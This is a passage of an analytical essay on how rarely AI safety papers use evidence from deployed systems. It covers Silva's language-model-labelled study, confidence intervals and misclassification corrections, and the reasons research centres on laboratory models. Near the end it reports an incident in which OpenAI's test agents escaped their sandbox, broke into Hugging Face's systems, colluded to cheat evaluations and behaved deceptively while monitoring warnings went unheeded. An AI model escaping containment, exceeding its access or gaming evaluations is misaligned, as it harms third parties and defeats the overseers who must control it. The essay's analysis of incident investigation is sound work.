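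The summary's opening line also applies the 4% to all generative AI papers, but that figure is for companies alone. With universities included, it is 5.6%, or 284 of 5,105 papers. Price (2025), in *New Working Paper From AI Disclosures Project*, repeated the "one in twenty" sentence on a library news site without mentioning the keyword search, so readers there could not tell what the researchers had counted.

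More seriously, the summary wrongly claims that 96% of the companies' "safety" outputs stop at pre-deployment concerns. The 96% is the share of all the companies' generative AI papers that remains after subtracting the 4%, or about 1,460 papers. The companies published the equivalent of only 255 safety papers in total, so at least 1,205 of the 1,460 were not safety research.

The study doesn't give separate safety percentages for companies, but the combined ones allow a rough correction. Applying them to the company papers in each row gives about 32 safety papers that matched the lists, or 12% of the 255, so about 88% didn't match any list. The same calculation for universities gives about 82 of 438, or 19%. The share of the companies' safety papers that stops before deployment would be lower than 88% if the lists missed many studies of systems in use.

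## Counting papers that use evidence from deployed systems

Strauss and colleagues searched abstracts for subjects such as medicine and finance, so their search could easily include laboratory studies. Silva had a language model record what kind of evidence each paper used, which comes closer to showing whether researchers had studied a system in use. The model classified 0.8% of safety papers, or about 17 of 2,182, as using evidence from deployed systems. Because that number is so small, classifying a handful of papers differently could change the percentage a good deal.

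### A study of anti-Black harm

Silva wrote the study with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, mainly to find out how AI research treats harm to Black people. They start from the work of Sylvia Wynter, who criticised modern Western thought for treating white, bourgeois man as if he stood for all humanity. They argue that AI safety has a similar fault, because it treats some threats as catastrophes for everyone but treats harm to Black people as bias and leaves it to ethics.

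They made three predictions and said beforehand what would contradict each one. First, they expected research on racial harm to be absent from the conferences that publish most safety papers. Second, they expected safety researchers to rely on measurements of models, and to use evidence from people, deployed systems and audits much less often than ethics researchers do. Third, they expected papers to describe racial harm as bias, even when a safety measure had caused it. The 0.8% figure comes from testing the second prediction.

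All three predictions held. Only eight safety papers mentioned race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Of the 254 papers in either field that focused on race, three described racial harm in safety terms. Three ethics conferences supplied more than half of the 254 papers but only 2.5% of the corpus. Some of the race-focused papers found that toxicity filters or alignment training harmed speakers of African American English, but they presented this as an ethics problem.

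Silva acknowledges that the definitions create part of this divide, because they send most work on social bias in language models to the ethics class. The study uses several measures meant to be independent of the class. One of them, the number of safety papers that mention race, still depends on it, since a paper on a chatbot's racial bias would usually have been classed as ethics already. The finding that authors at these conferences rarely call racial harm a safety problem is stronger, because the model recorded each paper's wording separately from its class.

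### How each paper got its labels

Silva used two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight language model. The first sorted all 69,290 papers into classes, putting 3,172 in safety and 5,202 in ethics.

The second version reread those 8,374 papers using about 4,100 words of instructions. It rated the safety or ethics concern in each paper as a side note, a goal equal to others, or the main goal. Excluding the papers in which the concern was a side note left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

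This step could remove some papers about real products. For example, a bank's engineers might describe how they built a customer service chatbot and mention its filters in only one sentence of the abstract. The paper might contain good evidence from use, but the model would probably rate safety as a side note. The step removed 990 papers in the safety class, and the evidence figures don't cover them.

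The model also recorded each paper's topic, methods and evidence. The seven evidence labels were automated metrics, a language model's judgements, human evaluation, participant studies, deployed cases, formal proofs and argument alone. A paper could have several labels. For example, one that reported automated scores for a chatbot's live conversations could get both "automated metrics" and "deployed case".

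The published codebook doesn't define "deployed case" any further, so it's unclear whether the label covers a supervised trial in a clinic, a company's internal use of a model, or a test of a commercial model through its API. Silva plans to release the full instructions once a venue accepts the paper, which should make the label easier to judge.

### The evidence in safety and ethics papers

The table gives the main results for methods and evidence. The numbers of papers are calculated from the published percentages.

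| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% (about 2,047) | 68.5% (about 2,895) |
| Model internals | 37.6% (about 820) | 2.2% (about 93) |
| Attacks | 21.4% (about 467) | 3.5% (about 148) |
| Human studies | 1.1% (about 24) | 10.5% (about 444) |
| Participant data | 1.1% (about 24) | 9.8% (about 414) |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% (about 17) | 4.8% (about 203) |
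| Audits | 0.4% (about 9) | 4.9% (about 207) |

Ethics papers used evidence from deployed systems about six times as often as safety papers, and audits about twelve times as often, but more than nine in ten ethics papers used neither. Automated metrics were the most common kind of evidence in both fields.

A study that checks a live hiring tool for discrimination could be labeled both "audit", for its method, and "deployed case", for its evidence, so adding the rows could count some papers twice. The rows for participant data, deployed systems and audits add up to 2.3% for safety papers, so even a broader definition of "deployed" that accepted all three would include at most 2.3% of those papers.

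About 14 times as many safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups as used evidence from a deployed system. The model labeled 246 safety abstracts (11.3%) as mentioning such harm, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts. A single sentence about harm was enough to count, but general references to "harmful content" or catastrophe were not.

Of the 77 papers that named Black communities, all in the ethics class, about 15 (19%) used evidence from deployed systems. That is nearly as many as in all of the safety research.

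### Topics and trends

Three topics account for 72% of the safety papers: interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming (422) and alignment training (398). Only 18 papers are about monitoring, and 17 use evidence from deployed systems. These are not necessarily the same papers, because a monitoring paper can rely entirely on stored data, as in the saliency map example.

Only 28 papers (1.3%) cover four topics closely tied to catastrophic risk: 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on dangerous-capability evaluations, two on control of untrusted models and one on biological risk. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports a similar shortage, with nine papers on control among 2,328.

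Silva sees an inconsistency because researchers justify the field by the threat of catastrophe but rarely study catastrophic risks directly. That is a fair description of the papers' topics, but each paper has only one main topic, and researchers who study interpretability or alignment training may well be trying to prevent a catastrophe indirectly. The small number of papers directly about catastrophic risks also complicates the argument about race. Safety papers at these conferences seldom directly address discrimination or catastrophe, and are mostly about how models work, how they fail and how to train them.

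The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the corpus that year) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when it overtook the number of ethics papers (1,213). Because the field grew so much, a topic's share of safety papers can fall even when its number of papers doesn't. Agent foundations, for example, fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%, but its number of papers rose from six to about eight.

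Interpretability and monitoring also lost share, although the number of papers on them rose from 19 to about 417. Research on attacking and constraining models grew faster. Silva reports that the combined share of robustness, safeguards, alignment training and related topics rose from 18% to 60%, and links the change to the spread of chatbots.

About 85% of the safety papers date from 2024 or 2025, so the 0.8% mainly describes those two years. The study gives no yearly figures for evidence, and even with them, a trend would be hard to detect in 17 papers spread over six years.

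### Papers that the definition sends elsewhere

The 0.8% is low partly because the class definitions put much of the work on deployed systems under reliability or ethics. Some of Silva's rules for borderline papers have the same effect. Interpretability work that gives general insight into models counts as safety, even if the researchers study a toy model, so a study of how a small network stores information would be in the safety denominator. Work on explanations for people affected by a decision counts as ethics, so the denominator would exclude a study of whether loan applicants understood a bank's automated explanation.

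The numerator is so small that reclassifying a few papers would change the safety share considerably. If 20 of the roughly 203 ethics papers with evidence from deployed systems counted as safety instead, the share would rise from 0.8% to 1.7% (37 of 2,202). Studies of toxicity filters that fail some groups of users could reasonably be reclassified, since these filters are meant to make systems safer.

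Pooling the two fields avoids having to decide where each paper belongs:

- Safety papers with evidence from deployed systems: about 17 of 2,182
- Ethics papers with evidence from deployed systems: about 203 of 4,226
- Both fields together: about 220 of 6,408, or 3.4%

The pooled figure of 3.4% suits readers who count discrimination and loss of privacy as safety problems. It mostly reflects ethics research, because ethics papers make up two thirds of the papers counted and more than nine tenths of those that use evidence from deployed systems. It also leaves out reliability, which many researchers count as safety. Silva recorded evidence only for safety and ethics papers, so it is unclear whether adding reliability papers would raise or lower the figure.

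### How much chance could explain

A count of 17 could have been somewhat higher or lower by luck. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. Silva uses Wilson intervals, which work better than the simplest formula when a share is close to zero. If p is the observed share, n is the number of papers and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, then the Wilson interval is:

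(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 17 papers out of 2,182, p is 0.00779 and the calculation is:

- Centre: (0.00779 + 0.00088) ÷ 1.00176 = 0.00866
- Margin: (1.96 × 0.00194) ÷ 1.00176 = 0.00379
- Interval: 0.00487 to 0.01245, or about 0.5% to 1.2%

The study covers nearly every main-track paper at the ten conferences, not a random sample, so there is no sampling error in describing those papers. The interval makes sense if the papers are used to estimate something broader, such as the general habits of researchers who publish at these conferences. Those researchers could have an underlying rate of 1.2%, for example, and still have produced only 17 papers in these six years.

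The Wilson interval for ethics is about 4.2% to 5.5%. The two ranges are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the fields. But a Wilson interval doesn't account for labeling errors.

### Missed papers and false matches

The model might miss a paper that used evidence from a deployed system, or it might wrongly label one that did not. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of papers with such evidence that the model labels. Specificity is the share of papers without it that the model leaves unlabelled.

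Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain a correction that dates from 1978. It starts from the fact that positive results are a mixture of correct and incorrect ones:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

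Solving this for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Silva doesn't report the sensitivity or specificity of the "deployed case" label. Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible values when no such data exist. The next table does this for the 17 observed papers.

| Specificity | If sensitivity is 30% | If sensitivity is 50% | If sensitivity is 80% |
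|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 99.5% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 99% | impossible | impossible | impossible |

The middle column shows how much a small change in specificity matters. Suppose that 30 of the 2,182 safety papers, a true share of 1.4%, used evidence from deployed systems, and that the model found half of them. If it also mislabelled 0.1% of the other 2,152 papers, it would count about 17 papers, of which 15 would be correct and about two would be false matches.

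If only 12 papers used such evidence and the model again found half of them, it would correctly identify six. If it also mislabelled 0.5% of the other 2,170 papers, it would add about 11 false matches, and the total would again be 17. The true share would then be 0.6%, and most of the papers counted in the published figure would not use such evidence.

The bottom row is impossible because a specificity of 99% would produce about 22 false matches even if no safety paper used such evidence, and the model found only 17 papers in total. Allowing for some luck, its specificity on this label must have been around 99.2% or higher. Many classifiers do worse. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a specificity of 96.8% when GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. That rate would have produced about 70 false matches among the safety papers,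 though judging similarity may be a harder task.

The low count doesn't limit the number of missed papers as it limits the number of false matches. But even with no false matches, the model would have to miss four out of five relevant papers for the true share to reach 4%. That is possible for a label based on abstracts, but it would be a very poor result.

Whether false matches or missed cases matter more depends on how common the category is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how often Pinterest users see content that breaks the site's rules. If 0.1% of what users see breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of everything it flags is wrong. The team therefore monitors false matches at least as closely as missed cases,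 and writes the model's instructions to keep false matches low. But their model is given the actual image and text to judge, while Silva's is given only a summary of the research, so missed papers are probably a bigger problem in a count based on abstracts.

A range can also allow for both chance and labelling error. Correcting both ends of the Wilson interval for 50% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity gives a range of about 0.8% to 2.3%. With 99.5% specificity, the range is 0% to 1.5%. The lower end of this second range comes out slightly below zero and, as is usual, is set to zero. Both ranges are wider than the 0.5% to 1.2% that allows for chance alone, and they would be wider still if they allowed for uncertainty about the error rates.

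The comparison between the two fields may also be inaccurate. Ethics abstracts more often describe who was harmed and by what system, so a model may identify evidence from real use more easily in them than in safety abstracts. If the model found 80% of the relevant ethics papers but only 50% of the relevant safety papers, with no false matches, the true shares would be 6.0% and 1.6%. Ethics researchers would then use such evidence about four times as often as safety researchers, instead of six times.

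Researchers can estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people label some of the same papers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this approach for language models that grade answers. The sample labeled by people has to be large enough, as a medical example from Edwards and colleagues shows. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In an earlier study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given a negative result for 31 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because specificity was estimated from only 32 people.

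A rare label makes this harder. To be reasonably sure that specificity is at least 99.9%, a researcher would need more than 3,800 negative papers with no false matches, which is more than the whole set of safety papers. Reading the 17 labelled papers to see which ones belong would be much easier. Finding the missed papers would take longer, because it means searching the other 2,165.

### What the study's own checks cover

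Silva had a second model, Google's Gemma 4, repeat the classification on samples of papers, with the same instructions. The study reports how often the two models agreed, along with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Adjusting for chance can make a big difference to the measured agreement, as it does in these results.

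| What the models decided | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics | 98% | 0.89 |
| Whether the concern was more than a side note | 85% | 0.46 |
| Whether the abstract mentioned social harm | 85% | 0.70 |
| Which group of topics the paper belonged to | 85% | 0.83 |
| Whether the paper focused on race | 98% | 0.75 |

The models agreed 85% of the time on three of these decisions, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranges from 0.46 to 0.83. Most papers passed the "side note" test, so two models that passed nearly every paper would often agree by chance. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 72%, which gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72), or 0.46. For social harm, chance agreement was about 50%, which gives 0.70. Two models would rarely pick the same topic by chance, because there were many to choose from, so 85%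 agreement on topic is a much better result, with a kappa of 0.83.

The "side note" decision affects the 0.8% because it determines the denominator. Silva calls it the weakest label, though kappa may understate its reliability. Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that is less sensitive to lopsided categories, was 0.79. When the models disagreed on the label, one of the study's authors agreed with the original model in 29 of 34 cases.

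The reported checks don't cover the evidence labels, so agreement on the "deployed case" label is unknown. The samples would also have been too small to measure it. The second model re-read 100 randomly chosen safety papers that did not focus on race. At a rate of 0.8%, about one of those papers, or none, would have evidence from a deployed system.

A high rate of agreement on this label would mean little without kappa. Suppose two models each labelled 17 of the 2,182 papers as using evidence from deployed systems, but had no papers in common. They would disagree on 34 papers and agree on the other 2,148, or 98.4%. Kappa would be about −0.01, which shows that they had no useful agreement about which papers used such evidence.

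Comparing the models' answers also can't reveal errors that both make. Two models that read the same abstract will both miss a deployment that the abstract doesn't mention. The author who reviewed the disagreements also used only titles and abstracts, and didn't check papers on which the models agreed.

Other results from the review suggest which errors are likely. When the two models disagreed about whether to keep a paper, the author sided with the second model in 18 of 30 cases, and in all 18 the original model had wrongly kept the paper. Keeping too many papers enlarges the denominator, although the second reading removes some of them. The original model also made four errors in judging whether a paper named Black communities, and all four were missed papers. Silva gives "dark-skinned patients" as an example of wording that implied a community without naming it. The model could miss a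 deployed system in the same way if an abstract mentioned "our users" or "a production assistant" without saying that the data came from real use.

### What abstracts leave out

Authors choose what to put in an abstract, and they may leave out evidence from deployed systems. For example, a team might test a new filter on three public benchmarks and then on a week of traffic from a company's chatbot. If the abstract gives only the benchmark scores, the model will probably record only "automated metrics". Abstracts can also cause false matches, such as when authors call a dataset "real-world" because people wrote the questions, even though no system was in use during the test.

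Silva says the figures describe what researchers in each field choose to put forward. The 0.8% is therefore best read as the share of safety papers whose abstracts appear to rely on evidence from a deployed system. The share with such evidence anywhere in the text could be higher, and nobody has yet measured it for this corpus.

Reading more than the abstract takes far longer, so studies that do it tend to be small. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) preregisters a study of at least 30 alignment papers, meaning that it publishes the plan before the results are collected. The papers will be sampled at random from four areas: training with human feedback, red-teaming and safety evaluation, interpretability, and robustness. Two people will code each paper for five practices and report how well they agree. Preregistering a count of deployment research would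 stop researchers from adjusting the definition of "deployed" after seeing the result.

The five practices are reporting worst-case results, sharing materials, getting independent verification, discussing uncertainty and reporting completely. None of them concerns deployment. So far, Navaie has published a pilot covering ten papers, which he coded alone. Nine discussed their remaining uncertainty and four reported worst-case results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or external red-teaming of its main claim.

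For zero papers out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 27.8%. An upper limit above one in four is weak support for Navaie's conclusion that independent verification can't be common in alignment research, though the conclusion may be right. The measure also misses some verification, since a paper can't cite a replication that another team publishes later.

In a separate audit of eight well-known papers, Navaie used rules that would help in counting deployment research. Coders could use the main text, the appendices and anything the paper linked to, but not the authors' reputation or promises to supply material on request. If the evidence was unclear, they gave the lower score and noted why. Under rules like these, the week of chatbot traffic in the filter example would count even if it appeared only in an appendix. A second person coded three of the eight papers, and agreement between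 coders, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.79, based on only 24 scores.

A sample of 30 would still be too small to check the 0.8% figure. If 1% of safety papers used evidence from deployed systems, a random sample of 30 would contain none about 74% of the time. Finding none would give a Wilson interval of 0% to 11.4%, which includes both the 0.8% for safety and the 3.4% for safety and ethics together. A researcher would have to read about 190 full papers and find no examples to bring the upper limit down to 2%.

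## Why research concentrates on laboratory models

Researchers have found that most safety papers don't study deployed systems, however they define "deployed". Critics of the field have blamed commercial incentives, a lack of access to data, and a preoccupation with catastrophe. Two other possible explanations are that conferences reward quick experiments and that work on deployed systems appears in places the counts don't cover. Each explanation implies that the shortage should be worst in particular areas, so the existing figures provide a rough test.

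### Companies and evidence against their own products

Strauss and colleagues argue that AI companies have financial and reputational reasons not to publish evidence that their products cause harm. Such evidence could put off customers, invite regulation or help people suing the company. By 2025, AI developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented personalities, also faced lawsuits claiming that its chatbots were designed to be addictive and had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. A company facing such claims might well study whether users become dependent on its chatbot, but its lawyers would have good reason to keep the results private.

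In the keyword search, 6% of universities' papers and 4% of companies' papers matched a list for high-risk uses. If self-protection by companies were the main explanation, the gap should be much larger, because universities have no chatbot to sell. Self-protection by companies also can't directly explain why about 94% of universities' papers matched none of the lists.

The gaps on the most embarrassing subjects could be large even if the overall gap is small. The next table shows the share of each group's papers on each subject (out of 3,578 for the universities and 1,527 for the companies).

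| Subject | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Behaviour (persuasion, addiction, sycophancy) | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Commercial | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Disclosure | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The companies' shortfall comes almost entirely from medicine, misinformation and finance, and the universities' medical and business schools could explain the gaps in medicine and finance. The two groups' shares are nearly equal on behaviour, disclosure and copyright, where a company would seem to have the most to hide. This only partly supports the idea that companies avoid subjects that could embarrass them. The numbers are also tiny. The copyright row is based on the equivalent of five papers, and some of the six company papers on behaviour may be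 laboratory work on reward hacking.

Commercial pressure could also be strong without affecting these percentages. Strauss and colleagues found signs that companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was steepest at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding back research for competitive reasons. If a company stops publishing half of its laboratory research and half of its research on products, the share of its papers about products stays the same.

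Companies may also be selective about which harms they report. According to Strauss and colleagues, almost all the risks that companies disclose are cases of malicious use. For example, Anthropic reported in 2025 that people had used Claude for recruitment fraud and to run networks of political bots. In such cases, the customer is at fault. Companies have said much less about harm from products that may be working as intended, such as a companion chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking all night. A keyword search by subject can't distinguish these two kinds of harm.

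### Who holds the records

Strauss and colleagues give lack of access as another cause. Developers hold the conversation logs, the reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust their models and the results of internal tests. Outsiders can study only incidents that reach the press, tests of publicly available models, and conversation data that is old or heavily summarised. For example, an outsider could learn from Anthropic's Clio summaries that many people ask Claude about their health, but couldn't read a conversation in which Claude gave bad advice.

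Access to data doesn't fully explain the pattern, because companies have the data and still don't publish more research on real use than universities. The keyword search found slightly less from companies, and the rough estimate for testing papers was about the same for both groups. Strauss and colleagues therefore argue that incentives matter too, since companies have little reason to publish what their data shows, and the independent researchers who would publish it can't get it. They add that when academics work with a company, the company typically restricts what they can see and must approve the publication.

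The combined explanation of access and incentives fits these figures, but it would fit many different ones too, such as companies publishing far more than universities (because of access) or far less (because of incentives).

Ethics researchers have no special access to company logs, yet in Silva's corpus they used evidence from deployed systems about six times as often as safety researchers did. Many studies of real use don't need a developer's records. Bean and colleagues recruited their own participants, the Boston researchers checked patients' charts, and Al Hasan and Biswas read public complaints on GitHub. Only 1.1% of Silva's safety papers used data from participants, compared with 9.8% of the ethics papers. Lack of access to company data can't be the main reason for that gap, because anyone with a budget and ethical approval can ask people to try a public chatbot.

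Some questions require a company's records. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior.

The result was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, they reviewed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts. Nobody outside OpenAI could have collected this material.

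According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, although its own report traces related behaviour back to May. The investigators also couldn't question the model that was mainly responsible, and OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access to it either.

Readers disagreed about how independent such an investigation can be. In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a post about the report, one reader argued that it wasn't independent at all, because OpenAI could redact the text and decide whether to invite the investigators again. Another pointed out that OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and then twice invited the team back when the data proved insufficient. METR states that, apart from exceptions noted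 in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This answers the concern about redaction but not the one about future invitations.

METR had already proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers in charge, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Strauss and colleagues had proposed a broader plan in 2025, under which verified academics would receive limited samples of usage records, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed.

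Their plan also includes safe harbours, which legally protect companies that share data and researchers who probe systems. They base this on American banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions and protects them from civil lawsuits when they do so in good faith. Without such protection, the logs a company shares could be used as evidence against it.

### The model as the source of danger

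Strauss and colleagues also blame concern about existential risk, the possibility that AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. If a capable enough model might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of its own, the danger comes mainly from the model and less from how a particular clinic or app uses it. Evidence from use would also come too late if the first serious failure were irreversible. In their account, this outlook spread from philosophy to the companies and then to universities, through centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

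Silva's study describes a more specific route, which starts with the safety frameworks that the leading companies publish. These set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or escaping human control. The thresholds require tests, and the tests influence which research gets funded and published. Most of the frameworks set no threshold for discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions, and NVIDIA's requires an ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale".

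Papers directly about catastrophic risks are scarce at the conferences, as are purely theoretical ones. We might expect many papers on catastrophic risks if concern about catastrophe were shaping the field in this way. Dangerous-capability evaluations, the tests that the frameworks most obviously call for, account for only 11 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers. This low count is weaker evidence against the explanation than it looks, because companies run many of these tests themselves and report them in system cards, which conference counts leave out.

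The explanation could still hold if work on interpretability and alignment training is meant to prevent a catastrophe indirectly. This is quite plausible, and it would explain why those topics are so popular, but none of the counts recorded why researchers chose their topics. If papers on those topics support the explanation as much as papers on catastrophe do, almost any mix of safety papers would support it.

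A larger problem is that the explanation conflates which harms researchers study with where they study them. Silva quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who said that once humanity is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". That is a reason to work on extinction before biometric surveillance, but not a reason to study laboratory models instead of deployed ones. METR, which works mainly on catastrophic risks, is asking for more evidence from real incidents. People who fear that AI agents will escape human control have good reason to study what agents already do inside companies.

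The histories of AI safety and AI ethics may matter more than what researchers believe today. According to Silva's study, AI ethics grew out of investigations of systems in use, including face analysis software, search engines and a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. Safety research began largely with arguments about systems that nobody had built yet and that therefore couldn't be observed in use. New researchers tend to copy the methods of well-known papers, which could keep each field close to the kind of evidence it started with. This would explain the gap between the two fields without assuming that most safety researchers share a particular view about extinction.

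### What conferences and funders reward

A laboratory experiment is usually faster and cheaper than a study of people using a product. A researcher can run a fixed set of questions on a new model in an afternoon, and another team can repeat the test exactly. Bean and colleagues had to recruit 1,298 people, and their results on models from 2024 appeared in 2026. The Boston researchers had to wait eight weeks to check their patients' charts.

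Machine learning conferences have annual deadlines, and reviewers expect results on current models. A doctoral student who needs several papers to get a job would take a risk by spending two years studying how a clinic uses a model. The company that supplies the model might also replace it halfway through, so that the two halves of the study measured different products.

Studying deployed systems can be expensive even for researchers who have access to the data. According to readers of METR's full report, the Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI model output at ordinary prices, and OpenAI paid for it. The team had so little time that it relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, mostly using a model that had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, the AI's analysis didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Few university groups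 could afford an investigation like this, and those that could would still need people to check the AI's analysis.

If pressures such as conference deadlines matter, safety papers should rely mainly on measurements that a computer can produce without new participants. In Silva's corpus, 94% of safety papers used automated metrics. This doesn't show that deadlines are responsible, because interpretability researchers would need such measurements even with unlimited time. The pressures should also affect other research at the same conferences, and 68.5% of ethics papers in the corpus used automated metrics.

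The effect of funding is harder to trace. Interpretability became the largest safety topic at the machine learning conferences although grants earmarked for it have been small, whereas much of the money for AI governance arrived before most of the papers. Part of this mismatch between funding and research arises because grants for an organisation's general costs and companies' own research budgets aren't recorded under any topic. Since 2023, governments have also become major funders of safety research, and much of their money has gone to evaluations. An evaluation can test a model on its own or a finished product used in a hospital, so even a complete list of grants by topic wouldn't show how much money supports research on deployed systems.

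### The same shortage in AI for social good

Research on AI for social good offers a useful comparison because its researchers say they want to help particular communities, and they have little reason to protect a commercial product. In *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026) reviewed 112 papers from 2015 to 2026 on agentic AI (systems that plan and take actions) in areas such as health, disaster response and public services.

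Only 28 of the papers (25%) reported any real-world deployment or small-scale test. Of these, 23 reported small tests, mostly ones in which recruited participants tried a system. The other five (4.5% of all the papers) described a system that its intended users were using in their ordinary surroundings. Most of the remaining 75% proposed a design or tested one in simulation.

The five field deployments among the social-good papers give a 95% Wilson interval of about 1.9% to 10%. Silva's 4.8% for ethics papers falls within that range, and the 0.8% for safety papers falls below it. So work on deployed systems is also scarce outside safety research, but the shortage may be more severe in safety. The difference is larger for small tests. About a fifth of the social-good papers were small tests, while only 1.1% of Silva's safety papers used data from participants.

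However, the two sets of papers aren't closely matched. Nemkova and colleagues excluded purely theoretical work with no identifiable system and required every paper to address a social problem. Silva's safety papers include hundreds on the inner workings of models, and many of those describe nothing that anyone could deploy.

The labels are also rough. Two language models coded the social-good papers from titles and abstracts, and a person independently coded 50 papers. The better model agreed with the person on deployment status 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.48. Agreement across all the papers was probably higher, because the researchers deliberately filled the 50-paper sample with papers on which the models disagreed. Still, the 4.5% represents only five papers, so adding or removing two or three would change it a lot.

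In the review, papers on systems built on language models reported a deployment or real-world test about as often (14 of 54, or 26%) as papers on older kinds of agent (10 of 46, or 22%). This is some evidence against changing products or closed company records being the main obstacle, since either would be expected to reduce testing of language model systems more. Those systems often depend on a company's product, which may change without notice, while older agents usually run on software that the researchers control. The share also barely changed over time, at 28% before 2023 and 25% afterwards. With so few papers, the review could have missed a moderate difference, but probably not a large one.

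These researchers had mostly designed the systems themselves, so they didn't need a developer's permission to try them out, but most still stopped at a proposal or a simulation. Cost and career incentives fit that pattern better than corporate secrecy or fear of extinction does. Safety can also be a good reason to stop. Nemkova and colleagues acknowledge that a disaster response system could hurt people if deployed too early.

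They also found little systematic discussion of failures and want conferences to reward papers that explain why a deployment failed or why a team decided against one. At present, a team that spends a year with a city government and then abandons its system may have nothing reviewers would accept. A count of published papers would then miss its close study of a real setting.

### Work that the counts leave out

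The shortage may be smaller than it looks if researchers publish their work on deployed systems elsewhere. The clinical studies and the study of coding assistants, for example, were all published outside Silva's ten conferences. Companies also publish threat reports on how criminals and governments misuse their products, but these rarely become conference papers.

Relatively few missing papers would change the safety figure. Adding 73 papers on deployed systems to Silva's 17 would raise the share from 0.8% to 4%, because (17 + 73) ÷ (2,182 + 73) is 4.0%. Reaching 10% would take about 224. But a fair count would also have to add the laboratory studies from the same journals and websites, and there could be thousands of those. Widening the corpus will therefore raise the number of papers on deployed systems, but it may not raise their percentage.

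Strauss and colleagues left out system cards. Many of the results in system cards come from tests before release, so including them could lower the share of deployment research. Not all developers publish system cards. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe the use of such documents as uneven and say that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

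As companies adopt a safety method more widely, research on its use also becomes more likely to carry a label other than "safety". Training models on people's judgements, for example, began largely as a safety topic and is now a standard step in making a commercial chatbot. An engineer who studies how that training affects customers may describe the work as product quality and not mention safety.

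A conference count would miss evidence such as the August 2026 reports on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's 37-page technical report reconstructs what the agents did and covers the alerts from monitoring tools, the decisions staff made at the time and the reasons safeguards failed. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to check the main findings. METR's 91-page analysis relies more on the agents' messages and written reasoning.

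Some of these findings are about people and procedures. In late June, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a test but advised that the run could continue. After a second alert in July, they took the affected system offline and fixed some of its weaknesses, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how significant it was that the agents were communicating with one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. A test of the model alone could show that it was capable of an attack, but not that staff would see an early warning and let the run continue.

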